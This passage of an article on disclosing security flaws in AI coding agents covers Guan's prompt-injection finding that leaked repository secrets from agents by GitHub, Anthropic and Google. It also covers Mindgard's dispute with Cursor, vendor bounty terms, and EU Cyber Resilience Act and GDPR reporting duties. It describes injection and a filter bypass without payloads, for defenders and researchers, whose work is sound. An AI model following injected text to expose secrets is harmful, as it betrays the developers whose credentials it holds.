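GitHub at first closed the report, saying that the problem was known and that it couldn't reproduce it. Guan replied with the relevant part of GitHub's code, which showed that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this theft. GitHub then reopened the report and paid him.

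Not every project that used these agents was at risk, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs started by an outsider's copy of a project. Some projects override that setting. Guan told Lyons he knew "for sure" that some users had pinned a vulnerable version, meaning they had set their jobs to use one fixed release. Pinning is a common precaution against tampered updates, so some of the more careful users missed the fix. Their vulnerability scanners could not flag the old version because the flaw had no CVE.

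Updating would not have fully protected them either. Guan says the secrets could still be read another way after Anthropic blocked the one command. He recommends giving the agent a short list of permitted tools and only the secrets it needs. An advisory could have given everyone this advice on the day Anthropic paid him.

The Next Web suggests that attackers already exploit such flaws, but Guan describes only his own tests and names no victim. Anthropic and Google have since published records for other flaws in their coding agents, so both can evidently do so when they choose. GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) dates Google's record to 24 April, nine days after Guan's post. Anthropic's is CVE-2026-54316, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026).

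### Mindgard and Cursor

In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard published an unfixed flaw in the Cursor code editor. On Windows, Cursor looked for a helper program called git.exe in several places, including the project folder. If a hostile project contained a file with that name, Cursor ran it as soon as the developer opened the folder. The dispute raises the same questions about disclosure as a prompt injection flaw would, although this flaw doesn't involve prompt injection or any AI model.

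| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard reports the flaw by email |
| Mid-January 2026 | Cursor's security chief replies that an automated invitation to its private bounty had failed. Mindgard resubmits, and the programme closes the report as out of scope |
| By 20 January | HackerOne reopens the report, reproduces the flaw and confirms that Cursor has the details |
| February to April | Mindgard asks for updates and gets no answer |
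| 30 April | Mindgard confirms the flaw in version 3.2.16, the last it tested |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes full details |
| 15 July | Cursor replies on its forum |
| 17 July | VulnCheck, another security firm, publishes a CVE |
| August | Cursor announces a fix and tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later |

Mindgard waited 211 days before publishing the flaw. The Hacker News (2026) quotes it calling full disclosure the "nuclear option", for use when everything else has failed. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* suggested some ways users could protect themselves, such as blocking the program in project folders or opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable virtual machine. Cursor did respond to another report during those months, publishing an advisory in February for a different Git flaw reported by Novee.

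Cursor said in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) that the flaw was outside the scope of its bounty programme because customers share responsibility for what they open. It also said the practical risk was limited and recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode. It apologised only for leaving Mindgard without an answer.

Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* argues that developers open unfamiliar projects every day to inspect them, and that doing so shouldn't run the code. Cursor's Workspace Trust setting is off by default, and its restricted mode disables the AI features people buy Cursor for. Mindgard accepts that a company may choose what its bounty pays for, but treats customer safety as a separate question.

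Mindgard has the better argument, because Cursor can't expect customers to take responsibility for a decision that the product never shows them. Cursor later changed the code so that a planted git.exe no longer runs, which suggests that a fix was practical all along. Trust settings may also not be a complete answer. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, describes another Cursor flaw that let a project run commands before the trust check. Cursor fixed that flaw in three days and then closed the report as informative, a label for reports that need no action.

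It is less clear that publication forced the fix. A customer wrote in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* that press reports quoted Cursor as having addressed the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard's post. If that date is right, publication mainly forced Cursor to talk about the flaw. The customer's security team had paused its use of Cursor because it couldn't find an official statement saying which version was safe. Cursor later confirmed that it had changed its code and said the criticism of its communication was fair.

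The CVE entry in VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) scores the flaw at 8.8 but lists only version 3.2.16, the one Mindgard had tested. A scanner that relies on that entry would miss other vulnerable versions, and only Cursor knew the full range.

### When a fix is late or the vendor says no

The main argument for publishing an unfixed flaw is that users can then protect themselves. Attackers may already know about it. The Hacker News reports that in June another firm, Cymulate, had described the same kind of flaw in several coding tools, including GitHub's, Google's and OpenAI's, and that none of those vendors had shipped a fix by then. A vendor that rejects a report also has a weak case for secrecy, since it has said there is nothing to fix.

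But publishing a flaw reveals the attack to people who didn't know it, and many users will never see the warning. The same prompt injection may also work on other companies' agents. Guan's pattern worked on three agents. Users of a hosted service may have no workaround except to stop using it.

A researcher can reduce the harm from publishing a flaw by describing the entry point, the permissions involved and the effect, but leaving out the text of the working injection. Defenders lose little, because a filter for one wording misses paraphrases. Other researchers can't check the claim without the text, but the author can share it with them privately.

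Google summarises its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Researchers must give it "reasonable notice" to fix a flaw before they publish, or they lose the reward, but Google doesn't try to control what they disclose or how. It also comments on drafts that researchers share. This is a good model, although Google doesn't specify how long researchers must wait, and they have no reward to lose once it has rejected their report, as was the case for the researcher who published an attack on YouTube's Ask Studio.

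The mail assistant's owner could avoid most arguments by setting a date in advance. Ninety days is a common limit in ordinary software, and a harness fix should rarely need that long. The terms might read:

> We ask you to wait 90 days from your first report before you publish. If we need longer, we will explain why and ask you to agree to a new date. If we reject your report, or don't answer for 30 days, you may publish after giving us a week's notice. If someone is already exploiting the flaw, we will warn users without waiting for the fix. We may comment on your draft, but your payment will not depend on what you say about us. We also ask you to leave out other people's data and the exact text of any injection that still works.

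The 90 days start with the first report so that a lost email or failed invitation doesn't extend the wait.

### When the law requires a notice

Neither of the two most relevant EU laws requires a company to report every flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, even to products already on the market. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, whatever kind of product holds it.

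Under Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must report a vulnerability once it learns that somebody is actively exploiting the flaw. The Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw on a system without the owner's permission, so a good-faith researcher's test doesn't count. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. The reports go to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents have a similar timetable, but the final report has a different deadline.

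Whether the Act covers an online AI service depends on how the company supplies it. The Act covers a product's remote processing if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. The mail assistant's phone app can't summarise anything without the owner's servers, so the Act covers both the app and the servers. The Act probably doesn't cover a service that people use only through a website, though the provider may have to report serious incidents under another EU law, the NIS2 Directive.

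From 11 December 2027 the Act will also require manufacturers to publish information about fixed vulnerabilities once an update is available. In justified cases they may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. From that date, manufacturers will find it hard to defend fixing installed software in the EU without publishing an advisory.

The GDPR applies when a security failure exposes, alters or destroys personal data. Under Article 33, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, must tell the controller without undue delay.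 In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring controllers to notify authorities only of high-risk breaches, so an owner should check which rules are in force.

### Both laws applied to the mail assistant

Suppose a researcher extracted only invented invoices from a test account, and the log search found no other case. The owner has no evidence of malicious use, and no personal data was exposed, so neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the GDPR requires a report. The owner should still record how it reached that conclusion. If the researcher had accidentally opened a real customer's invoice, the Cyber Resilience Act would still not require a report, but the GDPR might, because an outsider would have seen personal data.

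Now suppose that at 10:00 on a Monday an analyst confirms that somebody used the flaw to steal contracts from three users. The contracts contain names, salaries and bank details.

| Deadline | What the owner must do |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Send the early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Thursday, 10:00 | Send the fuller notification under that Act and, if the owner is the controller, notify the data protection authority |
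| Without undue delay | Tell the three users, and tell the people named in the contracts if the owner is the controller |
| 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | Send the final report under the Cyber Resilience Act |

If the three users work for companies that bought the assistant, those companies are probably the controllers and the owner is their processor. The owner would then tell the companies, which would notify the authority and the people named in the contracts. The owner would still have to send its own reports under the Cyber Resilience Act.

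The 24-hour deadline falls before the owner has finished testing the confirmation step, so the early warning will have to describe a flaw that engineers have contained but not yet fixed. Each victim's notice should name the stolen file, the date and the address that received it. A message that mentions only "a security issue" wouldn't help someone whose bank details are in the contract.
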